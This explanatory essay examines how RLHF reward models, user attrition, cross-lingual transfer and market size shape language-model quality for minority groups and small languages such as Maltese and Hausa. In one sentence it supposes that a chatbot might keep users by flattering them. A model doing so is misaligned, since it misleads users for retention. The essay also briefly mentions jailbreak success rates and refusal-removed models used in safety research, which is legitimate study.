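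where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose 90% of raters mildly prefer answer 1 and pick it with probability 0.6. The other 10% strongly prefer answer 2 and pick it with probability 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for answer 1.

| | Share of raters | Chance of picking answer 1 | Score gap from their votes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Minority | 10% | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.55 | 0.20 |

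Pooled support for answer 1 is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, so the score gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Answer 1 wins, although the minority's preference is about five times as strong as the majority's. The reward model would learn the same gap if every rater slightly preferred answer 1, so nobody could tell from the score that some raters strongly disagree.

With a minority this small, answer 1 would also win if the company averaged the two groups' score gaps. But if the minority made up 18% of raters, answer 2 would win on the average gap, while answer 1 would still win the pooled vote with 51%.

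Training the model on these scores magnifies the difference, although a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its earlier behavior. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formula, in which training multiplies the odds of giving answer 1 by e^(score gap ÷ penalty strength). If the model used to give both answers equally often and the penalty strength is 0.1, it will give answer 1 about 88% of the time after training. With a stronger penalty of 0.5, it would do so about 60% of the time. So 55% support among raters can turn into 88% of the answers, including those that the minority receives.

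*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well one reward model predicts the choices of two groups with different preferences, using GPT-4 to play the raters. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second fell to 49%, no better than chance. When it was ten times as large, accuracy was 42% for the second group and 72% for the first. Most of the drop in accuracy for the second group had already happened at two to one, so a group doesn't have to be tiny to lose its influence.

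A group may fare worse without being outnumbered. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated three groups of 20 raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model agreed with one group 56% of the time and with each of the other two only about 41%. This is weak evidence, since it comes from 60 artificial raters and 20 prompts, but it is consistent with how averaging works, because a compromise between conflicting tastes can be closer to one of them than to the others.

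### When the reward model cannot see who is voting

A reward model's input includes the question and the answers, but usually not the rater's identity. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from that input.

In one hypothetical example, a company's chatbot helps American high-school students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This makes the chatbot slightly better for most students, but low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

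Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and each lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while each low-income student gains 20. Mentioning the grant then provides an average benefit of 3.2 points per student, but an answer that mentions it loses four out of five comparisons, so the reward model gives it a much lower score. This only requires that most of the customers giving feedback have high incomes.

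Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count if it is trained on unlimited data and raters compare every pair of answers equally often. This rule scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives.

The Borda count doesn't always favour the majority. Suppose only 60% of customers have high incomes. They like an answer that leaves out the grant best, then one that mentions it briefly, then one with a long section on it. The other 40% like the brief mention best and the answer without the grant least. The answer without the grant wins 60% of its comparisons. The brief mention wins 40% of comparisons against no mention and 100% against the long section. Its average is 70%, so it comes first. But if the company never showed raters the answer with the long section, the answer without the grant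 would win by 60 to 40. The result depends on which answers raters see. This is another reason why the narrow range of answers that Zhang and colleagues found matters.

Collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem. A vote records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them, and Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that no method can always work out the average benefit from such votes. Asking people how much they value each answer would help, and the sliders that Kirk and colleagues used for PRISM come closer to doing this. But if strong preferences get more weight, a few people with extreme views could steer the model. Raters can also gain influence under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences.

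The team's partial remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people may be judging the answer by different standards. The team tried this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. For prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Using the low end of each answer's range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The method can reveal that people disagree, but someone still has to find out who disagrees and why.

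### Few votes in Hausa, hidden votes in English

Unlike income, language is visible in the prompt, so the reward model can learn one set of preferences for questions in Hausa and another for questions in English. English speakers' preferences therefore don't automatically override those of Hausa speakers. The reward model is less accurate for small languages mainly because it has so few comparisons to learn from. If 50 people compare two answers, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 5,000 people.

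When a low-income student writes in standard English, their question about college may look just like a rich student's, so the reward model averages the two students' preferences. Collecting more feedback, which would help Hausa speakers, wouldn't change this. Identifying the user's group in the prompt would help, so Ramesh and colleagues add a description of the group to each prompt. Commercial chatbots may pick up such details when users mention them, but many users won't think to, and some would rather not.

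The distinction isn't perfect, because Hausa speakers disagree among themselves, and a reward model can average away the preferences of a minority of them too. Someone in Kano who gives up on Hausa and writes in English gets answers shaped by far more feedback, but her preferences may be lost among those of millions of other people writing in English.

### When badly served users leave

So far the groups have stayed the same size. In practice, people who get poor answers may leave, and the company then has even less feedback from people like them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe this with a simple rule:

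next period's users = current users × share who stay + new arrivals

Suppose group A has 900 users. Each period, 90% of them stay and 90 new users join. Group B has 100 users, but the model works less well for them, so only 70% stay each period, and 10 new users join.

| | Start | After one period | After two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Group B | 100 | 80 | 66 |
| Group B's share of users | 10.0% | 8.2% | 6.8% |

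If nothing else changed, group B would level off at about 33 users, or 3.6% of the total. But in the process that Hashimoto and colleagues describe, the company retrains its model on current users' data, so as group B shrinks, the model makes more errors for its members and even fewer of them stay.

This can happen even if the two groups start out equal. In one of the team's simulations, both groups were the same size and the model was about equally accurate for each. Slightly more people from one group happened to leave, and retraining then favoured the other. After about 300 rounds, accuracy for the shrinking group was falling rapidly in most runs. Equal treatment is unstable when improving the model for one group makes it sufficiently worse for the other.

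The rule assumes that people decide independently whether to stay, that more errors always drive more of them away, and that new users arrive at a steady rate. It also assumes that the company trains only on its current users' data and tries to minimise the average error. Several of these assumptions fail for chatbots. Users may stay despite errors, as with the wrong dose. A bad reputation could also reduce arrivals, making group B shrink faster. But a company can hire annotators from a group that has left.

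People also stay with different services for different reasons. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) gives the example of loan applicants, who may stay if the lender approves them, whether or not its decision was accurate. Similarly, a chatbot might keep users by flattering them. Retention is therefore an unreliable measure of how well a model serves its users.

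### Corrections that spread to other languages

Small groups may not fall behind, mainly because of cross-lingual transfer, in which behaviour learned in one language spreads to others. A correction made for English-speaking subscribers could also reach a Polish speaker with a free account.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested this in 12 European languages. They took two versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 model that other developers had altered to stop refusing harmful requests, and retrained them on pairs of replies, each with a refusal to imitate and a harmful answer to avoid. One set of training runs used only English pairs, and another used equal numbers in all 12 languages. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers, averaged over Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian,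 which the team classed as lower-resource.

| | Before retraining | After training in English only | After training in all 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model (8 billion parameters) | 59.0% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Larger model (70 billion parameters) | 68.7% | 9.1% | 0.8% |

English training alone removed most of the harmful answers in both models. In the smaller one, it left 6.2% of Latvian answers harmful, compared with 8.1% after training in Latvian. Training only in Latvian helped English much less, and the model still gave harmful answers to 35% of the English requests. Training carried over better between closely related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Spanish and Portuguese.

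But some failures don't show up in the averages. The larger model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of Slovenian requests after English-only training, compared with 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. Some of that difference may be because the multilingual training set was 12 times as large. The smaller model became safe partly by becoming less useful. After English-only training, it was nearly 40% less likely to reply in the user's language when the request was in German, Czech, Slovak or Slovenian. A Slovak speaker who doesn't know English can't learn anything from a refusal in English, even though the refusal is harmless.

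These models had also refused harmful requests in all 12 languages, though less reliably in some, before anyone removed that behaviour. The English training may therefore have restored behaviour that was still partly there, which could be easier than teaching something new.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) worked on a larger scale in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They used AI models to turn 2,000 harmful English prompts into training data in 44 languages, replacing the dangerous words with placeholders so the translating model would be less likely to refuse. They then trained several small models and tested them in up to 60 languages. One version of Llama gave harmful answers to 15.9% of the test requests before training and 2.0% afterwards. Languages missing from the training data improved nearly as much as those in it.

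This is encouraging for languages too small to get their own training data, but it doesn't show that English alone would have been enough. Another model in the study, a version of Olmo that its developers had already trained to be safe, gave harmful answers to none of the original English requests but to 13.7% of the translated ones. The team's training also had drawbacks. Llama's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, which the team thinks may be due to the quality of the general examples it mixed in. A version of Olmo refused 19.8% of harmless requests after the training, up from 2.7%.

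Transfer between languages extends beyond refusals. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) studies reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Training in French raised scores on French tasks by 25.6 percentage points, and training only in Spanish raised them by just 1.0 point less. English was often not the best language to train in. For two of the models, Bengali transferred best to Chinese. For Swahili and Telugu, however, other languages were poorer substitutes for training in the language itself.

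Much of this pattern probably arises because a model can represent a sentence and its translation in similar ways internally, so a change to how it handles one also affects the other. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that training in English to reduce toxic text worked better in languages whose sentences the model could match to their English translations. That study covered no low-resource languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in such languages connect only weakly to the patterns models use to represent harm in English. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that transfer is weakest in languages the model has barely learned, where people need it most.

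Training one model to imitate another can also make it less safe. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a model to refuse harmful requests in several languages this way. When the researchers didn't filter the examples, some ambiguous refusals interfered with the student model's training, and attempts to trick it succeeded up to 16.6 percentage points more often.

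A reward model trained in one language can also work in another, which matters for companies with few annotators in a language. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) reports that people preferred models trained with another language's reward model to models without such training, and that these reward models sometimes worked better than one trained in the target language. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that English reward models outscored those trained in the target language by 3% to 4% on average on a multilingual test.

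However, a reward model reused for another language still reflects the tastes of its original raters. If English-speaking raters like long answers or secular advice, the model may reward them in Hausa too. This matters most for questions about religion or family, where tastes differ more.

These experiments tested habits, general preferences and reasoning, but not whether correcting a fact in English also corrects it in other languages. A model that learns in English to suggest a clinic when unsure might also do so in Hausa, but it is less clear that a corrected malaria dose would carry over.

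### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can also change the training itself so that it no longer maximizes the average. Chakraborty and colleagues' max-min method first sorts raters into groups by assigning each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices. It then retrains each reward model on its own raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. After that, it trains the main model in small steps. At each step, it finds the group whose reward model gives the current answers the lowest average score and adjusts the main model to raise that score.

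Chakraborty and colleagues tested the max-min method on three pairs of groups, using GPT-4 to judge whether the trained model's answers beat the original model's. Ordinary training on feedback with ten majority raters for each minority rater produced a model that won about 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards but only 45% by the minority's, so the minority would have been better off with the original model. The max-min model won about 57% by either group's standards, so protecting the minority apparently didn't make the model worse for the majority.

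That result is probably too good to rely on. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points may be chance. The team also appears to have trained the separate reward models on equal numbers of raters from each group, but a company would have fewer raters from a small minority. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that the minority must supply roughly 20% of the data before the method comes close to treating both groups equally. With less, the minority's reward model is too inaccurate to be a good guide.

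Their alternative uses everyone's votes to learn what people have in common, and the minority's votes only to learn how it differs. In one test, the majority wanted film reviews to be short, while the minority wanted them to be short and positive. With a minority of 1%, the reviews scored 0.69 by the minority's standards, compared with 0.59 under the max-min method and 0.81 for a model trained with perfect knowledge of what each group wanted. On mathematics problems, the new method also did better for small minorities, but the max-min method did better once the minority reached 15%. Hausa speakers want many of the same things as everyone else, such as correct doses, so a company could learn those from English votes and use its few Hausa votes to learn what Hausa speakers want differently.

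Ramesh and colleagues give each group a weight instead of a separate reward model, and the weight rises when the model performs badly for that group. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and the model's errors, measured on a common scale, are 0.4 for one and 0.9 for the other. Multiplying each weight by e^(error) and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives about 0.38 and 0.62. The next round of training therefore concentrates on the group with more errors.

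The team tried this on Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved results for the worst-served group and narrowed the gaps between countries. The model apparently served Egypt and Japan worst at the start. Japan is rich and supplied more data than any of the others, so neither wealth nor plentiful data guarantees that a model will serve a country well. The team warns that focusing on the worst-served group can lower average performance, and offers a setting that balances the two.

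The weighting method and the approach of Mukherjee and colleagues both require the developer to know or work out which group each example belongs to. A company can easily identify a text's language but may not know the user's income or ethnicity. Hashimoto and colleagues designed their method for cases where the groups are unknown. It ignores every example whose error is below some threshold and weights the rest by the square of the amount by which their error exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.5, an error of 1.0 counts 25 times as much as an error of 0.6, regardless of who wrote the text. If the model serves one group badly, that group's examples will tend to dominate the training.

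They tested it on a program that suggests the next word as people type. The program learned from 366,361 tweets, some in African-American English and the rest in standard American English. About 1,000 people recruited online each retyped ten tweets in one of the two varieties with the program's help. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the program. The team fed the answers into its retention rule to simulate what would happen over time. With the new method, typical satisfaction among those typing African-American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0, and the share who would stay rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for those typing standard English.

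Participants only said in a survey whether they would stay, and saying yes is easy. If the increase held up in practice, it would matter. With 85% staying instead of 70%, group B in the earlier example would level off at about 67 users, twice as many as before. The method can't tell a neglected group from bad data. If someone filled the training set with nonsense, the model would make large errors on it, and training would concentrate on the nonsense. The team also considers the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions.

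None of these papers reports using its method in a commercial model, and no major provider is publicly known to use one. The experiments used small models, and many of the raters were simulated.

A company could also use weights to favour its highest-paying customers. Suppose that in the example at the start of this section, the 10% of raters who strongly prefer answer 2 each bring in ten times as much revenue as the others, and the company weights each vote by revenue. Support for answer 1 would drop from 55% to 34%, and answer 2 would win. No company is known to do this either, but it would be simpler than protecting a neglected group, because a company already knows what each customer pays.

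## Does performance across languages track money?

If companies mainly fixed the errors that affect people who bring in revenue, their models would tend to work better in the languages of large or rich markets. Hakimov and colleagues tested this more directly than anyone else. They had nine models play 14 games in the 24 official languages of the European Union and in Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian.

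The games test whether a model can use a language to complete a task. In Taboo, one copy of the model describes a word without using certain related words, and another copy guesses it. In other games, the model negotiates over how to divide a set of items or finds its way around a map described in text. A program checks whether the players followed the rules and succeeded, so no person has to judge the answers. The score is the share of games the model completes times its average quality in those games. A model that completes 90% of its games with an average quality of 80 out of 100 scores 72.

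### Measuring the money behind a language

The method behind the earlier comparison of Maltese with Hindi gives a language's market size, which Hakimov and colleagues call its economic footprint. The sum covers every country where the language is official:

economic footprint = sum of (country's GDP × share of its people who speak the language)

GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Maltese is official only in Malta, which had a GDP of about $25 billion in 2024. About 88% of people there speak it, and multiplying GDP by that share gives Maltese an economic footprint of about $22 billion. The footprint of English is $34.4 trillion, more than 1,500 times as large.

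The footprint is only a rough guide to what a company could earn from a language. 66% of Belgium's output counts towards Dutch and 82% towards French, because many Belgians speak both. People who speak Irish but use chatbots only in English still add to the footprint of Irish.

The team then compared the languages' order by footprint with their order by score. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.78 for the seven open-weight models, though only the two highest were statistically significant. For the two commercial models, the correlations were −0.13 for OpenAI's GPT‑5.4 and −0.02 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

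GPT‑5.4 scored 92.0 in Maltese and 91.8 in English. Claude scored 84.4 in English and 75.6 in Maltese, but it still beat every open-weight model in Maltese. Mistral-Large-3, an open-weight model, scored 54.6 in English and 12.3 in Maltese. Model size doesn't fully explain the differences, since Mistral-Large-3 has far more parameters than two other open-weight models that scored higher on average.

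The results for web text were similar. Two large public collections of web pages hold about 35 trillion words of English but less than 2 billion each of Irish and Maltese. The amount of text in a language had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the open-weight models' performance, but only 0.03 and 0.06 with the commercial models' performance.

Dividing each footprint by the number of speakers gives a rough income per head, which can be compared with the scores in the same way. The first two rows of this table are Hakimov and colleagues' results, except the open-weight average for market size. That figure and the last two rows come from applying the same method to their published data.

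| Rank correlation of scores with | Open-weight average | GPT‑5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Market size | 0.60 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| Number of speakers | 0.58 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Income per speaker | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Among the open-weight models, market size predicts performance barely better than the number of speakers does, and income per speaker hardly predicts it at all. These models do worst in Irish, whose speakers rank as the richest at about $113,000 each, and better than average in Ukrainian, whose speakers rank as the poorest at about $5,000.

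Claude's performance has a correlation of 0.39 with income per speaker, the only sign in these data that a commercial model does better in languages with richer speakers. This is weak evidence, because one of twelve correlations could easily reach that size by chance. The correlation also drops to 0.28 without Spanish and Portuguese, in which one of the games seems to have been faulty.

### How far to trust the games

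In that game, Clean Up, two players sort objects into the right places. GPT‑5.4 scored 5 in both Spanish and Portuguese and at least 99 in every other language. The other eight models also scored close to zero in those two languages. Hakimov and colleagues think results like these come from the program that reads the models' moves, not from the models.

The fault matters because Spanish and Portuguese have large markets, so low scores in them could hide a link between money and performance. If GPT‑5.4 had scored 100 at Clean Up in both languages, its overall score in each would have been about 92 instead of about 85. The correlation between its overall scores and market size would then have been about 0.02 instead of −0.13, which is still practically zero. Similar faults may have lowered scores in some smaller languages. In one game where GPT‑5.4 scored 100 in English, it scored 3 in Irish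 and 10 in Lithuanian.

A more serious problem is that each model played with copies of itself. Two copies of GPT‑5.4 could do well at Taboo in odd Maltese if they made the same mistakes, even though a Maltese speaker might struggle to follow them. Native speakers checked the translated games in only six languages, not including Maltese. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic also did the translating. Hakimov and colleagues didn't test the models that translated the games, but GPT‑5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 may follow instructions more easily when a model from the same company wrote them.

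GPT‑5.4 also scored above 90 in most languages, which leaves little room for differences to show. Each model played only one set of games per language, so small gaps could be due to chance. Still, it seems unlikely that a company that had neglected Maltese could produce a model that plays as well in Maltese as in English. But the games don't test medical knowledge or whether a model is [equally safe in every language](#), so a high score doesn't mean that parents would get the right dose.

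The result also doesn't explain why the commercial models do so well. OpenAI may have worked on Maltese specifically, or what its models learned in other languages may have carried over to Maltese. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that equal performance is possible but requires more than the text on the public web.

Money may matter more in the choice of model than in the choice of language. Running all the games in Maltese cost $33.10 with GPT‑5.4 and $0.67 with Gemma‑4, a small open-weight model from Google. Gemma scored 41 points lower than GPT‑5.4 in English and 58 points lower in Maltese. Free accounts on commercial chatbots mean that many people don't have to choose a model by price, but a charity that builds its own service has to pay for the model it uses.

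### Paying more for a worse answer

A model can cost more to use in one language than in another, even when it performs equally well in both. Across all the models, the median non-English language cost 31% more than English and scored 10% lower, so a dollar buys very roughly 69% of what it would buy in English (0.90 / 1.31).

The figure is only rough because the language with the median cost need not be the one with the median score. Three invented languages show the difference:

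| | Cost (English = 1) | Score (English = 1) | Score per dollar (English = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Language B | 1.31 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Language C | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Median | 1.31 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

Here, dividing the median score by the median cost also gives 0.69, but the true median is 0.64.

Part of the extra cost comes from tokens, the units of API billing. A model's developer chooses the tokens by finding common pieces of words in a large body of text. Common English words are usually a single token, while many Maltese words take several. Hakimov and colleagues counted about 1.4 tokens per word in English and 3.0 in Maltese. French, German, Spanish and several other widely used languages needed between 1.4 and 1.9, and Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian between 2.6 and 3.1.

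GPT‑5.4 cost the team 22% more in Finnish than in English and 34% more in Maltese. The team concludes that Finnish, Maltese and Estonian speakers pay roughly twice as much as English speakers for the same task, but its own bills suggest a smaller difference. Counting tokens per word exaggerates the gap, because a single Finnish word can have the meaning of several English words. For example, *talossani* means "in my house".

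The cost figures are also flawed, because a model that breaks the rules early in a game uses fewer tokens and so looks cheap. Clean Up apparently failed only in Spanish and Portuguese, where Gemma‑4 seemed to offer nearly twice as much for the money as in English.

These costs can also make a company less willing to fix errors. Suppose individual subscribers pay $20 a month, and one who uses English costs $8 to serve, leaving a margin of $12. If the same use costs 31% more in Estonian, the margin falls to $9.52, so keeping a subscriber who uses Estonian is worth about a fifth less to the company.

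### What models know about poorer countries

The languages Hakimov and colleagues studied are mostly European, and none comes from South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. Studies that cover more of the world find a clearer link between performance and money, but they mostly test models on facts about countries, not on how well they handle languages.

*TiEBe* (2025), by Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, tested nine models, six of them commercial, with questions about notable events in 22 countries since 2015. The questions were based on news stories and other sources cited on Wikipedia, and the models were tested in English and in a main language of each country. The results below are for events before 2023, which all the models should have had a chance to learn about.

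| Rank correlation of accuracy with | Questions in English | Questions in the country's language |
|---|---|---|
| National GDP | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Human development | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Average years of schooling | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Population | 0.15 | 0.02 |

GDP here is the national total, so it measures the size of the market. But it is also population multiplied by GDP per head, and population alone predicted almost nothing, so income per head probably matters too. The human development index, which combines income with education and life expectancy, also suggests this.

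Language accounts for only part of the gap. For 12 of the countries, the models were at least 20 percentage points less accurate than for the United States. The gap reached 41 points in places such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, even though the local-language questions there were in French, which the models handle well. The models had evidently learned less about events in the Congo than about those in the United States.

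News coverage could explain much of this. Rich countries produce more journalism, and people write more about them on Wikipedia, so training data contains more accounts of what happened there. Almeida and colleagues suggest that such differences are the likely cause. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may do better.

In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) compared the errors of four models directly with GDP per head. A survey had asked people in 125 countries how many of their fellow citizens would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and the models predicted the average answer in each country.

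All four models were more accurate for richer countries. GDP per head accounted for 11% to 27% of the variation in their errors, depending on the model, and internet use accounted for 8% to 24%. The two are hard to separate because people in rich countries are more likely to be online.

Some of this pattern may come from the question. People almost everywhere underestimated their neighbours' willingness to pay, but by less in several Western European countries. Two of the models, GPT‑4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, predicted that people's guesses would be much more accurate than they were. Their predictions would therefore be closer in those richer countries even if the models had no better information about them. The models were also small or old by current standards, and the test involved opinions about climate change, so it doesn't show that a chatbot gives poorer people worse answers to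 their own questions.

### African languages

Test results in African languages fall between these results and those from Europe. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compares models on seven kinds of task in English and 14 African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Wolof. The tasks include reading comprehension, mathematics and translation.

| Model | English | African languages | Share of English score kept |
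|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4.1 (commercial) | 81.0 | 67.0 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (commercial) | 79.7 | 66.5 | 83% |
| Gemma 3, 27B (open-weight) | 79.5 | 52.6 | 66% |
| Gemma 2, 27B (open-weight) | 80.6 | 43.5 | 54% |

These four models perform similarly in English. In the African languages, the commercial models are far ahead, as they were in Maltese and as Gemini was on Gabriel and colleagues' medical questions in Hausa. But the commercial models score a sixth lower in the African languages than in English, whereas GPT‑5.4 did no worse in Maltese than in English.

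The gap between English and African languages depends on the task. GPT‑4.1 was almost as good at identifying a text's topic in African languages as in English, scoring 84.8 against 89.7. In mathematics, it scored 59.9 in African languages and 82.4 in English. A company that tested only topic identification might think it had little left to fix.

Google's two Gemma models also suggest that market size isn't decisive. The newer model scored nine points higher than the older one in African languages and one point lower in English. African economies can't have grown enough between the two releases to explain the change. Google may have been preparing for future customers, or it may have found more text in those languages.

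These commercial models date from around the start of 2025, so current ones may have narrowed the gap. Few studies have carefully compared newer models. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), no earlier study had systematically compared several current commercial models on translation for both Hausa and Fongbe, a language of Benin.

Almeida and colleagues provide a little evidence on South Asia. In most of the countries where they also asked questions in a local language, the results differed from English by less than three percentage points on average. The two sharpest drops were in Amharic, used for Ethiopia, and Tok Pisin, used for Papua New Guinea. Hindi had no comparable drop, although India was poorer per head than Papua New Guinea by their figures, with a 2015 GDP per head of about $1,600 compared with about $2,500. India has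 a vastly larger total market and many more people writing online, and either could explain why Hindi did better. However, a model translated the questions, and if its Tok Pisin was poor, bad translations caused part of the other models' drop in that language.

### Money, text or speakers?

Before chatbots became popular, *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) proposed a way to measure how well language technology serves the world. The measure divides a system's performance in each language by the best performance possible, multiplies the result by the language's share of total demand, and adds up the results for all languages, so the total depends on how demand is defined.

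Suppose language A has 10% of the speakers and 90% of the income, and language B has 90% of the speakers and 10% of the income. A model performs at 90% of the possible maximum in A and 30% in B.

| How demand is measured | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| By income | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.84 |
| Each language equally | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.60 |
| By speakers | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 | 0.36 |

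A company that weighted its tests by revenue would think it was doing well while serving nine people in ten badly. Blasi and colleagues mainly weighted languages by number of speakers or treated them all equally, while Hakimov and colleagues' footprint quantifies the economic side.

Blasi and colleagues also searched more than 60,000 papers for mentions of each language to measure how much research it receives. The GDP associated with a language's speakers predicted the number of papers better than the number of speakers did. The study didn't measure how well commercial products worked, however. GDP and the number of speakers also tend to rise together, so their effects are hard to separate.

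The team found 25 published studies of translation from German into English and 33 of translation from English into German. For Bengali, which has far more speakers than German, it found two studies of translation into English and none of translation from English. Researchers had little professional reason to cover more languages, since papers that did weren't cited more often.

The wealth of a language's speakers is also hard to separate from the amount of text available in it. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) reports that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses. Languages spoken mainly in poorer countries are underrepresented online, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers. People who can afford computers and schooling write more of the text a model learns from, so the model could work best for the rich even if the company that built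 it ignored revenue completely.

Several studies suggest that performance depends on how much text is available in a language, though none rules out an effect of money. In the African tests, the amount of web text in a language had a rank correlation of 0.85 with GPT‑4o's success at identifying topics and 0.64 with its success at translation, but that comparison covered only 14 languages. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the grammar of 2,660 languages, with questions such as whether the adjective comes before the noun. In a sample of 100 well-documented languages, the size of a language's Wikipedia and the availability of annotated text predicted accuracy better than its region or language family. The team didn't test income, and knowing facts about a language's grammar isn't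 the same as using the language well.

Sometimes neither money nor the amount of online text explains how well models perform in a language. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) gave three models short puzzles in 12 languages. In one, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question was whether Mary deceived Lucy. Japanese speakers got 98% of such questions right. The models scored between 51% and 59% in Japanese, hardly better than guessing, although Japan is rich and has a great deal of text online.

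GPT‑4o scored higher in Catalan than in English, at 92% against 82%. Across all three models, scores tended to be higher in languages whose vocabulary is closer to Spanish, so Catalan probably benefited from its similarity to a much larger language. This is similar to how training transfers between related languages. Models can therefore perform well or badly in a small language because of the languages it is related to, regardless of who its speakers are or what they spend.

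### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

The most useful comparisons involve languages that are alike in one respect and very different in others. Hakimov and colleagues' data contain a few.

| | Speakers | Market size | Income per speaker | Open-weight average score | GPT‑5.4 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 1.2 million | $132 billion | $113,000 | 26 | 85 |
| Estonian | 0.9 million | $28 billion | $31,000 | 42 | 92 |
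| Ukrainian | 22 million | $112 billion | $5,000 | 50 | 93 |
| Arabic | 321 million | $2,444 billion | $8,000 | 42 | 79 |
| Italian | 56 million | $2,314 billion | $41,000 | 50 | 94 |

All nine models do better in Estonian than in Irish, the opposite of what we would expect if money decided performance. The two languages have similar numbers of speakers, and Estonian has more text online, but the Irish market is nearly five times as large and its speakers are much richer. The comparison is probably complicated by Irish speakers' easy use of English, since a company may lose little by neglecting Irish.

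Ukrainian and Irish have markets of similar size, but Ukrainian speakers are much poorer. All nine models again do better in Ukrainian. This is evidence against income per head as the explanation, but it can't separate the effect of the amount of text from that of the number of speakers, because Ukrainian has more of both.

Comparing Arabic and Italian suggests the opposite. Their markets are also about the same size, and eight of the nine models do better in Italian, whose speakers are fewer but richer. But Italian has advantages besides money, such as its similarity to Spanish. Every model also scored close to zero in Arabic at Wordle, a game about guessing five-letter words, which suggests that the game is poorly suited to Arabic.

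Adding Hindi and Hausa would help answer this question more than adding another European language. If models did worse in Hindi than in Maltese, that would support income per head as the explanation over market size, the amount of text available and the number of speakers. Hakimov and colleagues say that adding a language requires only translated game files, so the obstacle is funding. In a fair test, native speakers would also check the translations and play against the models. The test should record how many people use each language with a chatbot, because [some speakers switch to English](#) and the number of speakers is a poor guide to how much feedback a company gets.

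Even a perfect comparison at one moment can't show why a model improved, so researchers need to follow successive versions while one influence changes and the others stay roughly the same. Malta's offer of a free year of ChatGPT Plus could increase use of the service without adding much Maltese text to the web. If feedback from those users matters, OpenAI's models should improve faster in Maltese than in Estonian, while other companies' models should not. GPT‑5.4's score of 92 leaves little room for improvement, so detecting the difference would require a harder test.

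Releasing a large archive of Maltese broadcasts, as Hakimov and colleagues suggest for Europe's smaller languages, would increase the supply of text. If a shortage of text is the main problem, any developer's models should get better at Maltese after training on the archive, even if the developer has no paying customers in Malta.

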